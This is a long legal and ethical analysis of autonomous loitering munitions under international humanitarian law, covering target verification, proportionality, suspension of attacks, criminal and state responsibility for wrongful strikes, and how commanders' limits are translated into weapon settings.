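Sari tests this on the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars much as the six munitions do. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, compile the library of signatures and set how close a match must be. The Harpy then gathers signals, measures how well they match the library and selects one emitter. Sari considers the Harpy's share of the work modest, because it recognises a radar by the same feature that defines the target class and dives as soon as it has a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off.

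A signal identifies a type of radar but not who is using it or why. If a weather service in the box were using an old military radar, that radar's signal might match the library too. The commander has to rule out such cases before launch, because the munition cannot.

Sari's other example is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. Normally the pilot allocates a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for two classes of vehicle, air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, then ranks the vehicles it finds and tracks one until impact. This weapon would do much more of the verification itself. It would rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and it would have to keep tracking the right vehicle as it moved. If it also adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds, it could change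 the legal definition that people had given it.

States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States accepts a belief held in good faith, but not speculation. Sari thinks no single threshold can be right, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

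An officer can adjust the certainty he requires to the surroundings more easily than a munition can. A 90 per cent target match might justify a strike on a bare hillside but not beside a village. Near the village, an officer can ask for another look before attacking, but a munition applies the same threshold in both places unless someone has divided the map beforehand and set a stricter one for the village.

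### Choosing the weapon and weighing the harm

People must choose the weapon before activating it, because the munition has no part in the decision to use it. Software can help by comparing warheads, angles of attack and times of day. It can also make some final adjustments, such as the angle of the dive, but the commander decides whether to send an autonomous weapon at all. Legal review of the weapon before it enters service does not determine whether it suits a particular mission.

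According to the ICRC's position paper of December 2025, the duty to take precautions may require commanders to use a different weapon if they could feasibly use one that lets a person intervene before the strike or leaves time to warn civilians. They cannot excuse omitting a precaution on the grounds that the chosen weapon was too fast to allow it. If they have two suitable autonomous weapons and can recall only one, they may have to choose that one.

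People normally have to give the warnings as well, though a machine could broadcast them. A warning to everyone in the box would also alert the radar crews, who could move or switch off, so circumstances may not permit one. The duty to choose the target whose attack would least endanger civilians is harder to fulfil in advance. If two radars are transmitting, one in a field and one next to a school, and destroying either would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one in the field. A munition that dives on whichever signal it matches first cannot make that choice, so the commander would have to exclude the area around the school or keep the decision for an operator.

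To assess proportionality, the attacker has to estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, then judge whether the harm would be excessive. Computers already help estimate civilian harm by modelling blast and fragments. But Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI lacks the sophistication for the final judgement, which requires comparing two things with no common unit. The advantage also varies with the military situation. Destroying a radar an hour before friendly aircraft fly past it is worth more than destroying it after they have landed.

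Sari argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen a specific target. This fits badly with the wording of Article 57, which requires people to refrain from *deciding to launch* an excessive attack. A person decides to launch the six munitions, and he can weigh the possible strikes without knowing which of them will happen. For example, his staff might find that a strike on a radar anywhere in the box would be expected to kill at most one civilian. He could then judge whether one death would be excessive for the least valuable radar there. If not, it would not be excessive for the others either, as long as the facts hold.

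If the facts may not hold, Sari sees three ways to comply. The munition can send its findings to a person who makes the assessment, which requires time and a radio link. The armed force can automate the assessment, which current systems cannot do well enough. Or the designers can make the munition break off when it detects anything civilian nearby. This last option needs less advanced technology but rules out many useful attacks, and it would not work for a munition that senses only radio signals, which could not detect a family in a parked car.

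### A person at each step, or a lawful result

The ICRC argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to "machine processes". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the technical process is good enough for the attack. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the commander must assess every possible strike beforehand, whatever may trigger it, over the whole area and period, and allow for every reasonably foreseeable change.

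The ICRC concludes that commanders can make these judgements only within strict limits. It would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature and allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present. It wanted states to restore the first limit to the elements they were negotiating in 2026. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate under existing law if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike, or does not know what else might trigger one.

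The opposing view is that IHL regulates results, so armed forces may combine people and machines however they like if the expected and actual effects are lawful. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, associates versions of this reasoning with submissions from Russia, Israel and the United States in 2020. On this view, a person has to step in only where the machine is not good enough, and that need may disappear as machines improve. Switzerland and others replied that distinction, proportionality and precautions require value judgements that are not suited to automation. Germany, Australia and Britain came closer to a middle position, in which only people bear the obligations but may rely on machines that make unlawful harm less likely.

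Sari rejects the ICRC's categorical rule. Article 57 assigns the duty to verify a target, but does not require those who hold that duty to perform every step themselves. In his view, the phrase *ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque* in the equally authentic French text is not even confined to natural persons. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in cases of doubt, and a machine can apply that presumption by holding fire when a match is poor.

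Sari also argues that the ICRC must allow machines to make some legal determinations. If people must make every legal determination before activation, but nobody can verify a specific target until the weapon has found it, then no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

The ICRC has a better answer than Sari allows, at least for radars. An officer with strong evidence that only enemy military radars in the box emit certain signals has evidence about each of those radars, even though he has not picked out or located any of them. He has made the legal determination, and the munition applies it. The munition may still misread a signal, but the officer can judge beforehand how often that is likely to happen. It then makes little practical difference whether the final match is called legal or technical.

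The dispute matters more for a weapon that searches for lorries carrying troops. No evidence available at launch could show that every lorry matching the target profile two hours later will be carrying soldiers rather than fleeing families. The ICRC would forbid such a mission, while Sari would ask how well the weapon can tell troop lorries from civilian ones in those surroundings.

Sari has the stronger case on the text of Article 57, which does not reserve each step to a person. But even on his view, if an operator can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires the operator to take part, other things being equal. Sari would let the machine perform all four parts only if it can meet the required standard of certainty and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. Someone has to judge before launch whether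 both conditions hold.

### One strike or the whole mission

The protocol counts any act of violence against the enemy as an attack, even a defensive one, but does not define when an attack begins or ends. If the whole radar mission is one attack, a single judgement might cover six strikes over two hours. If each strike is a separate attack, each must be lawful on its own, and the commander needs a judgement that holds for all six.

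The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as an attack, but considers all of these attacks to begin when the weapon is activated. The United States told the CCW expert group in 2019 that a single firing might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two ways to decide when an attack begins. The first is to choose the moment when the weapon directly endangers someone, which could be when it starts searching or only when it picks a target. The second is to choose the act that sets the attack in motion, as the CCW's protocol on mines does by regulating the placement of a mine. For a munition, the closest equivalent to placement is activation, except perhaps where the munition has to fly to its search area before it starts searching.

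A commander cannot avoid his duties by choosing a late starting point for the attack. Constant care applies to military operations generally, including the flight to the search area. The duty not to launch an excessive attack applies when he makes the decision. An early starting point does make the duty to suspend the attack clearer, because that duty then runs from activation until the last munition has struck or stopped searching.

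The size of the attack also affects what the commander weighs. Suppose four radars cover an air corridor, and friendly aircraft can use it only if all four are destroyed. Destroying just one achieves little. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, say that attackers should assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, and this is also the position in the American manual. The ICRC accepts this for loitering munitions sent against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, provided that the larger attack is a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise the commander must weigh the advantage of each strike separately.

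Judging several strikes together could hide a bad strike among good ones. If three strikes on radars harm nobody and a fourth is likely to kill twelve people at a clinic, the average is three deaths per radar. But if the aircraft could avoid the fourth radar by taking a slightly longer route, destroying it adds little, and the commander cannot justify the twelve deaths by pointing to the other three strikes. Additional Protocol I also forbids bombardment that treats clearly separated military objectives in a town as a single objective. A commander should therefore be wary of treating all the radars in a built-up area as one target.

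### Forty minutes after launch

Suppose the commander launches the six munitions at 14:00. Drone footage from the morning shows two abandoned farms and no people in the box, so he judges that no strike there is likely to cause excessive civilian harm. At 14:40 about 300 refugees enter the box on foot, in a column 600 metres long. They walk at 4 km an hour, so they will still be there when the mission ends at 16:00.

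The refugees emit no radar signals, so the munitions will not aim at them, but a munition could strike a radar near them. If the warhead endangers people within 100 metres, and the radars are equally likely to be anywhere close to the 30 km of road in the box, each strike has roughly a one in forty chance of endangering the column. The chance that at least one of the six strikes does so is about one in seven.

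If the radars threaten many aircraft, those odds might not make the attack excessive, and the duty to cancel or suspend it would not yet apply. But the commander must also take constant care and all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, even harm that would not be excessive. If he can exclude the road from the search area by sending one message, with little loss of military advantage, he must do so. If a radar lorry joins the refugees for cover, a strike on it might kill dozens of people. Unless destroying the lorry is extraordinarily important, he must then keep the munitions away from it, or suspend the whole attack if he cannot exclude the road.

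When the link works, the duty to suspend the attack depends on somebody noticing the column and being able to act. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, advises that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The ICRC likewise wants commanders to keep collecting information during an attack where feasible. A commander who could have kept a drone over the road but chose not to cannot easily argue that the danger never became apparent.

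Suspending an attack takes time, even with a drone overhead. If the report takes four minutes to reach the commander, he thinks for two and his order takes one to arrive, a munition could strike in those seven minutes. Letting the officer watching the video suspend the attack himself would remove most of this delay. A commander can safely delegate the authority to stop an attack more widely than the authority to start one, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unlawful strike. A pause can still be disruptive, since the commander may have to turn back friendly aircraft if they are about to fly through the corridor.

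Without a link to the munitions, the commander can see the refugees on the video but cannot redirect the attack. He must still do what is feasible, perhaps by sending an aircraft to relay the signal, warning the refugees or having his own air defences shoot the munitions down. Under Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", without qualification, while the ICRC's version of the customary rule requires doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. Neither rule can sensibly require the impossible, so if he has tried everything feasible and failed, he has not broken the duty to suspend.

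His decision at 14:00 then becomes the main legal issue. If there was fighting near a town a few kilometres up the road, he could have expected refugees, and if the enemy had jammed the radio every day that week, he could have expected to lose the link. If both were true, he launched the weapons with reason to think that he could not stop them and that civilians would enter the area. If neither event was reasonably foreseeable, the launch may have been lawful even if refugees die.

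### How long and how wide an authorisation can be

IHL sets no maximum area or duration for an autonomous weapon's operation. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found that states mostly tied these limits to the surroundings: the more changeable the area and the more likely civilians are to be there, the closer the legal assessment must be to the use of force. A judgement made at launch can quickly go out of date.

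The column entered the box forty minutes after launch, moving at 4 km an hour, so at launch it was about 2.7 km outside. Staff would have seen it if they had checked the next 3 km of road as well as the box. In general, if a square box is *w* km wide, civilians move at *v* km an hour and nobody can intervene for *t* hours, staff need to check a square of (*w* + 2*vt*)² square kilometres to cover everywhere from which someone could reach the box before the mission ends.

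| Mission | Area to check for people on foot (4 km/h) | Area to check for vehicles (40 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km box, two hours, no link | 676 km² | 28,900 km² |
| 10 km box, 20 minutes, no link | 160 km² | 1,344 km² |
| 3 km box, 20 minutes, no link | 32 km² | 880 km² |
| 10 km box, two hours, constant watch and seven minutes to suspend | 120 km² | 374 km² |

The figures leave out rivers, closed roads and other limits on where people can go, so a commander may need to check a much smaller area. The commander could block the only road into a valley, or choose open sea with no shipping nearby. But for a two-hour mission on ordinary land with open roads and no communications link to the weapon, nobody could check an area the size of Belgium and be confident that no car would arrive. The commander would instead have to show that even if civilians arrived, no likely strike would cause excessive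 harm.

While staff watch constantly and the link works, they keep updating the judgement made at launch, so it only has to hold for the seven minutes it takes to suspend the attack. If the link fails after fifty minutes, the munitions have seventy minutes left and nobody can update the judgement. The commander could authorise two hours while contact lasts but only, say, ten minutes after it is lost, if the munitions can enforce such a limit.

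The expected military advantage can also disappear. If the munitions are there to protect aircraft that will have left the area by 15:00, a strike at 15:30 may bring little benefit to weigh against any civilian deaths. Unless destroying the radars would still help later operations, the authorisation should end at 15:00, even if the munitions have fuel for another hour.

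## Who is responsible when the weapon strikes the wrong target

Suppose one of the six munitions destroys a civilian weather radar inside the box and kills two technicians. Their families might want compensation, a criminal trial or the commander's dismissal, and each of these depends on a different kind of responsibility.

| Kind | Who bears it | What someone has to show | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
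| State responsibility | The state whose forces attacked | The forces' conduct breached an international obligation | Reparation, including compensation |
| Individual criminal liability | Anyone who committed, ordered or assisted a war crime | A criminal act and a guilty state of mind | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed crimes, and the superior culpably failed to prevent or punish them | Prison |
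| Disciplinary liability | Any member of the armed forces | A breach of orders or duty | Reprimand, loss of command or dismissal |

In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that its crew had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel and made payments to families, but charged nobody with a crime. People chose that target, so human control over a weapon doesn't guarantee a criminal trial when it hits the wrong target.

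State responsibility is the easiest kind of responsibility to apply to an autonomous weapon. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, including acts that break its orders. Members of the armed forces launched the munition, so the state is responsible for the attack whatever the munition's software did. Proving a breach is harder, because the deaths of two technicians do not prove that anyone skipped a feasible check.

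### Liability for other people's crimes

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, when his troops murdered and raped large numbers of civilians. An American military commission sentenced him to death without finding that he had ordered the crimes. In 1946 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene, holding that the law of war requires an army commander to take appropriate measures within his power to control his troops and prevent violations. The extract in the ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita* calls this "an affirmative duty". Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that American forces had wrecked Yamashita's ability to control his army and then condemned him for failing to control it. A commander who has lost contact with his munitions might make a similar complaint, but he launched them knowing that the link could fail.

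Later treaties set out the duty more precisely. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them and report them. Under Article 86, a superior may be liable if he knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led him to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies to a military commander if:

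- he had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes
- he knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so
- he did not take every necessary and reasonable step open to him to prevent the crimes, put a stop to them or refer them to the authorities.

The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control his forces properly. The "should have known" standard covers a commander who avoided finding out. Miller stresses in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they ought to distrust.

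### The Bemba acquittal

The deciding issue in the ICC's best-known case on Article 28 was what measures a commander must take. Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese armed movement called the MLC, sent its soldiers into the Central African Republic in October 2002 to support the country's president. Over four and a half months they murdered, raped and looted. The court convicted Bemba in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but in 2018 its appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

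Bemba had responded to the reports. The judgment of the ICC (2018) lists two inquiries, a further fact-finding mission, a court martial, and letters to the United Nations' representative and the head of a human rights federation. The trial judges had found these measures inadequate. The court martial tried only seven soldiers, for looting minor items and small sums of money. One inquiry considered only looting and apparently interviewed no soldiers. On the fact-finding mission, armed MLC men walked among the witnesses. The trial judges also concluded that Bemba mainly wanted to protect the movement's image. They suggested that he could have trained and supervised his troops properly, investigated seriously, given clearer orders or moved units away from civilians.

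The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors that the majority on appeal found in this reasoning. The trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes in a foreign country. They had wrongly treated his concern for the movement's reputation as proof of bad faith and blamed him for inquiries that other people carried out badly. They had also compared his measures with the full extent of the crime, although the proven crimes within the charges were one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillage.

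The two dissenting judges called the majority's analysis deeply flawed and noted that Bemba had not pointed to any investigation that was attempted and proved impossible. Sadat (2019), in *Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, writes that the judges' separate opinions created considerable confusion about the court's law, so the case is an uncertain precedent. Still, a prosecutor who follows it must show which measures were within the commander's power and why his response to the specific crimes was inadequate. A commander of autonomous weapons could point to test reports, a lawyer's advice and an abort signal. If the engineers tested badly or the signal failed, a court that agreed with the majority could not convict him for that alone.

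### Applying command responsibility to a munition

A munition that hits a weather radar has not committed a war crime, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind and the munition only compares signals with a stored library. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible for crimes committed by their subordinates, so without a subordinate's crime, the munition's commander is not liable under it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) also cites the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro's objection that a weapon is not its user's subordinate.

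The concept of effective control fits autonomous weapons a little better. A commander can confine a munition to a defined area more reliably than he can stop a platoon from looting. But courts look for control over people, shown by the power to give them orders and punish them. And if the commander cannot communicate with the munition after launch, he has little control over it from then on.

A commander should know that his troops are likely to commit crimes if he has received complaints about them. Poor test results and earlier strikes on the wrong target give a similar warning about a munition, but a new kind of failure comes without one. Justice in Conflict lists learning algorithms, misread sensor data and plain malfunction among the reasons why prosecutors would struggle to prove what a commander knew.

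A commander's duty to prevent crimes carries over well to autonomous weapons, since the commander can reduce the area of operation, shorten the mission or choose another weapon. The duty to punish does not carry over, because scrapping one munition won't deter another. The useful substitute is to investigate the failure, withdraw the model and have it repaired. In his account of human control, Miller, a US Army lawyer, would require designers to make sure that commanders can understand the weapon's limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and area of its use, and investigate any unexpected behaviour.

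Command responsibility still applies in full to the people between the commander and the munition. If a squadron commander deliberately sends munitions against a civilian airport, and the air commander learns of it and does nothing, a court can try the air commander under this doctrine. The doctrine fails only when the weapon kills unlawfully and no human subordinate has committed a crime.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

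Philosophers have a broader version of this problem, which Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no mistake. It has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
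2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limitations. And the more a system learns from experience, the less they can predict or control what it does.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because his orders influence its actions but do not determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
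5. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow's argument concerns future machines that act on their own reasons, not the radar munitions. He does not say exactly when a weapon becomes such a machine. He grants that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

Sparrow's claim that the commander cannot fairly be held responsible is doubtful even for an unpredictable weapon. An officer who sends a weapon he knows to be unpredictable into a town is responsible for taking that risk, whatever the weapon then does. Sparrow replies by comparing such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to bear full responsibility themselves. Yet in 2012 the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children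 and using them in combat, without having to settle who was to blame for each person the children killed. States could likewise make it a crime to deploy a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

That would leave wrongful deaths that follow a careful and reasonable deployment. Sparrow concedes that accidents happen in any war, and he objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. So his argument depends partly on how often careful users could not foresee a wrongful death.

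In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A defence minister could meaningfully promise to resign after a wrongful strike, but no court should imprison her for a crime she didn't commit, even if she volunteers. Schieman expects people to share responsibility for these killings much as they always have, with heavier burdens of foresight and competence. This is plausible, but it does not specify how much of the burden each person carries.

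### Reckless release

The simplest legal answer to the responsibility gap is to prosecute the commander for his own decision. If he releases the munitions knowing that they are quite likely to hit civilians, he may commit a war crime himself, and nobody needs to treat the weapon as his subordinate. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) explains that war crimes generally require wilful action, meaning intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. The Rome Statute is stricter and normally requires intent and knowledge, so a reckless commander is more exposed to conviction in some national courts than at the ICC.

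Commanders could use ignorance of how the weapon works as an excuse. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on ethical principles for AI, expected the United States to hold commanders responsible for voluntary, intentional and informed decisions to use the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* asks what "informed" would mean in practice. A commander can hardly study the code, and The Cove describes officers who must answer for recommendations from systems they neither built nor can fully audit. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that people who authorise a system they cannot reliably understand remain culpable. That is right when they know how little they understand, but too harsh on an officer who received a clear, well-supported but false description of the weapon.

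A commander who was merely careless also escapes prosecution for reckless release. Crootof accepts this result. She expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and thinks nobody should be criminally liable in those cases.

### Extending command responsibility

Other lawyers would extend the doctrine to careless commanders. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the theory of command responsibility will have to shift, and Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would recognise "digital subordinates". Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposes a standard he calls dynamic diligence, which would require commanders to keep assessing how an autonomous weapon performs and adjust the limits on its use. Commanders who failed to do so could be liable for the weapon's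 violations, much as they are for violations by their troops.

Margulies's standard suits a weapon that changes between missions. If a munition's software learned from each strike, a commander could not rely in June on a test report from January. But calling the weapon a subordinate establishes only the relationship that command responsibility requires, and the doctrine also requires a crime by the subordinate. Legislators would have to replace that second requirement, perhaps by making commanders liable for failing to prevent an act that would be a crime if a soldier did it deliberately. They would also have to decide whether a careless officer deserves the same stigma as one who let his men commit murder. Even then, a commander who tested, monitored and adjusted the weapon properly would not be liable if it went wrong.

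James Kraska, of the US Naval War College, denies that there is an accountability gap. He argues that military commanders are directly and individually accountable for every means of warfare they use, including weapons with AI, and that superiors can enforce this through political, institutional and legal sanctions. He is right about discipline. A navy can remove a captain whose ship runs aground without proving that he committed a crime, and it could do the same after a wrongful strike. But the commander answers to his own superiors, and the victims have no say. If his superiors wanted a fast campaign and got one, they may not be inclined to punish him for how he fought it.

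### The people who approve the weapon

Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, would shift the focus from the commander in the field to the officials who procure and approve the weapon. A field commander trains his soldiers, sets the tone of the unit and punishes early signs of indiscipline, so it makes sense to hold him liable for their crimes if he should have foreseen them. But he has almost no influence on how an autonomous weapon makes decisions. Developers determine that beforehand, and a senior official decides whether their work is good enough.

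Under what Corn calls "procurement responsibility", the official who approved fielding the weapon would be criminally liable if it violated international humanitarian law and the process for checking it had been objectively insufficient. Corn would require stronger evidence that the weapon will comply with the law than armed forces require for a new soldier, because experts can examine software more thoroughly than a recruit's mind and the field commander will have little chance to correct the software's faults. He wants decision-makers, not technicians or legal advisers, to bear the liability, because fear of it should make them cautious about fielding the weapon.

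Corn admits that existing doctrine does not support holding procurement officials responsible. Command responsibility presupposes a superior who can direct the people who commit the crimes, and a procurement official rarely commands anyone in the field. Assigning responsibility would also be difficult in practice, since six officials may have signed the approval over eight years, and some will have retired before the war. Corn's argument works best for a machine that reasons like a soldier. With radar munitions, the field commander still chooses the target class, area and duration, and those choices may matter more than anything the procurement official did. States would need to hold procurement officials responsible as well as commanders, and a sound approval process would still protect officials from liability for failures that nobody could foresee.

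### Compensation without fault

The remaining proposals would make the state pay without proof of fault. Crootof uses the term "war torts" for serious violations of IHL that should give rise to state responsibility, by analogy with the civil wrongs for which people sue each other. Scharf and Bazzy note that others favour strict liability, under which a victim must show only that the weapon caused the harm. A 1972 convention applies a similar rule to spacecraft, making a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978.

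Strict liability would cover harm that every fault-based proposal leaves out. It would also give armed forces a reason to buy better weapons, since they would pay for each mistake. However, few states at war would readily agree to compensate enemy civilians for attacks that complied with the law, and a rich state might treat the payments as a minor running cost. Compensation would also not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why that person acted.

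### Who would answer for the weather radar

A staff captain carelessly drew the box from a list of protected sites that was three months old. The current list included the weather radar, an old military model whose signal matches one in the munitions' library. The commander approved the box without asking whether anyone had checked it.

The state is responsible and owes compensation, because its officers could feasibly have checked the current list and failed to do so. The captain and the commander both neglected their duties, and their superiors can discipline them. This includes the commander, because delegating the map work did not relieve him of responsibility. Neither has clearly committed a war crime, because they were careless rather than reckless. Command responsibility does not make the commander criminally liable, because the captain's mistake was not a crime.

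This could change if the commander's lawyer had told him that a civilian radar of the same type was probably operating in the box, and he had launched anyway to save ten minutes. He would then have knowingly taken a serious risk with civilian lives, which could make him a war criminal under the recklessness standard. The main evidence would be the lawyer's message, the two lists and the munition's log. DKI APCSS is right that such records can make accountability clearer, provided investigators get to see them.

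**The manufacturer knew about a defect.** In this case the box is sound, and the munition strikes the weather radar in the rain. The radar is a modern civilian model that the munition should ignore. In the manufacturer's tests in heavy rain, the classifier mistook this model for an enemy radar in three of 40 trials, and the company left those three trials out of its report.

The commander relied on a report he had no reason to doubt, so he has committed no crime and probably no disciplinary offence. Most of the blame belongs to the people at the company who hid the results. They may have defrauded the government, but they are unlikely to be guilty of a war crime unless they knew how the army would use the munition and what would follow. Under Corn's proposal, the official who approved the weapon would be liable if he never asked for tests in rain and a sound process would have included them,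 but existing law does not make that a crime. The state may be responsible if its legal review of the weapon was inadequate, but a breach is hard to find if the review was thorough and the company deceived the reviewers.

Civil claims against the company have become more promising, at least in the United States. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects military contractors from some claims under state law, but the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp., et al* explains that this protection applies only where the government directed the specific conduct at issue. *Hencely* concerned a soldier injured in 2016 when an employee of the contractor Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court let the soldier's claim proceed because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of.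 Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected contractors to rethink how they price such risks.

The technicians' families could make a similar argument, since no army orders its supplier to conceal test results. Their case would still be harder than the soldier's, because Fluor supplied services, whereas the army approved this munition's design, and because foreign victims of a wartime attack may face other obstacles in an American court.

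After the first wrong strike, the commander also has new information. If he learns that the munition hit a weather radar in the rain, and sends six more into another wet valley the next day without asking why, he can no longer rely on the report and may have acted recklessly.

**Nobody was at fault.** This time the manufacturer reported every test, the official approved the weapon on good evidence, and the staff checked the box against current lists. At 14:50 the weather service replaces a broken radar with a borrowed old military set mounted on a lorry, without telling anyone. It looks like an enemy radar to the officer watching the drone footage, and the munition's sensors identify it as one.

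No one has committed a crime or a disciplinary offence. Since the officers took every feasible precaution, the state has probably not breached its obligations either. The families would receive compensation only if the state chose to pay or had accepted strict liability.

Heller argues that human soldiers also make mistakes for which nobody is criminally liable, so the lack of liability is no special objection to autonomous weapons. In this case he is right, because a pilot would probably have bombed the lorry too. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, disputes the comparison and attributes the accountability gap to people's reduced control over targeting. The comparison does fail when the evidence is ambiguous. A pilot who suspects that the lorry is civilian and bombs it anyway may be reckless, and a court can ask what he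 was thinking. If a munition's software gives the same lorry a low score that just passes the threshold, nobody had that suspicion, and the nearest human decision is the choice of threshold, perhaps made years before.

If a munition strikes the wrong target once in every 200 attacks, an army that launches 2,000 of them over a war should expect about ten wrong strikes. Perhaps nobody is to blame for any particular one. But the officials who approved the weapon and the commanders who kept using it knew the error rate, so they can be responsible for accepting the expected total.

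## How limits on authority are built into the weapon

How often a munition strikes the wrong target depends on where the commander sends it as well as on its sensors and software. The commander controls that risk through the terms of the mission. But those terms limit the munition only if somebody has turned them into settings, and the settings may not capture everything the commander meant by the order.

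### From an order to settings

A squadron commander might receive his authority in one sentence: "Attack the air-defence radars in the northern valley until our aircraft have left, and keep clear of the clinic." For a munition, staff have to replace "the northern valley" with the corners of a box, "until our aircraft have left" with a clock time, and "keep clear of the clinic" with a circle on a map. The munition may still attack at 14:55 even though the aircraft left at 14:30, and the circle will not expand to cover a tent that the clinic puts up across the road.

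For the radar mission, the settings might look like this:

| Term of the grant | Setting |
|---|---|
| Target class | Signals that match a library of enemy air-defence radars closely enough |
| Area | A box 10 km by 10 km, minus a circle of 500 metres around the clinic |
| Time | 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Number of engagements | Six, with a pause for fresh approval after the first two |
| Conditions for aborting | A faulty sensor, an uncertain position or a signal that stops |
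| Lost link | Continue for ten minutes, then stop |
| Who may change the settings | The commander may widen or narrow them; any officer on watch may narrow them or stop the attack |

These settings govern only the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues describe two further kinds of control: shaping the surroundings, such as by keeping civilians out of the area, and having a person supervise the attack and step in if needed. They doubt that settings alone could ensure compliance with IHL in most combat, because circumstances change too much. Armed forces already combine the three. According to the ICRC's position paper, many autonomous weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have operators who supervise them in real time and can intervene.

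### Conditions that must all hold

The grant of authority amounts to a list of conditions, some set by the commander and some by law. The munition may strike only if all of them are met.

| Condition | Can the munition check it? |
|---|---|
| The object is inside the area | Yes, unless the enemy falsifies its navigation signals |
| The time is inside the window | Yes |
| The number of strikes is below the limit | Yes for its own strikes; for a shared limit, only while the munitions are in contact |
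| Nobody has withdrawn permission | Only while the link works |
| No condition for aborting has arisen | Only if its sensors can detect that condition |
| The object matches the target class | Yes, with some rate of error |
| The object is a military objective | Not reliably |
| The people there have not surrendered | Not reliably |
| The expected civilian harm is not excessive | Not reliably |

If any check returns "no", the weapon may not strike, and a cautious commander will want "unknown" to count as "no". The checks on position, time and count are dependable because each compares a measurement with a number. The other checks are less dependable. An object's military status can depend on how people are using it, and surrender depends on what they intend. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on who is nearby and how much the target matters militarily at the time.

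The law requires the last three conditions whether or not a machine can check them. The commander therefore has to set the other conditions so that meeting them ensures the last three are met too. Boulanin and colleagues accept that this can work for objects that are military by nature and likely to stay so, such as warships, but not for a bridge unless somebody also controls the surroundings in real time.

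Designers could program a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but Boulanin and colleagues object that it would still lack a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances. If a radar crew climbed out and sat by the road with their hands on their heads, a soldier would understand that they were surrendering, but software that checks only for a white flag would not.

### How the box changes the error rate

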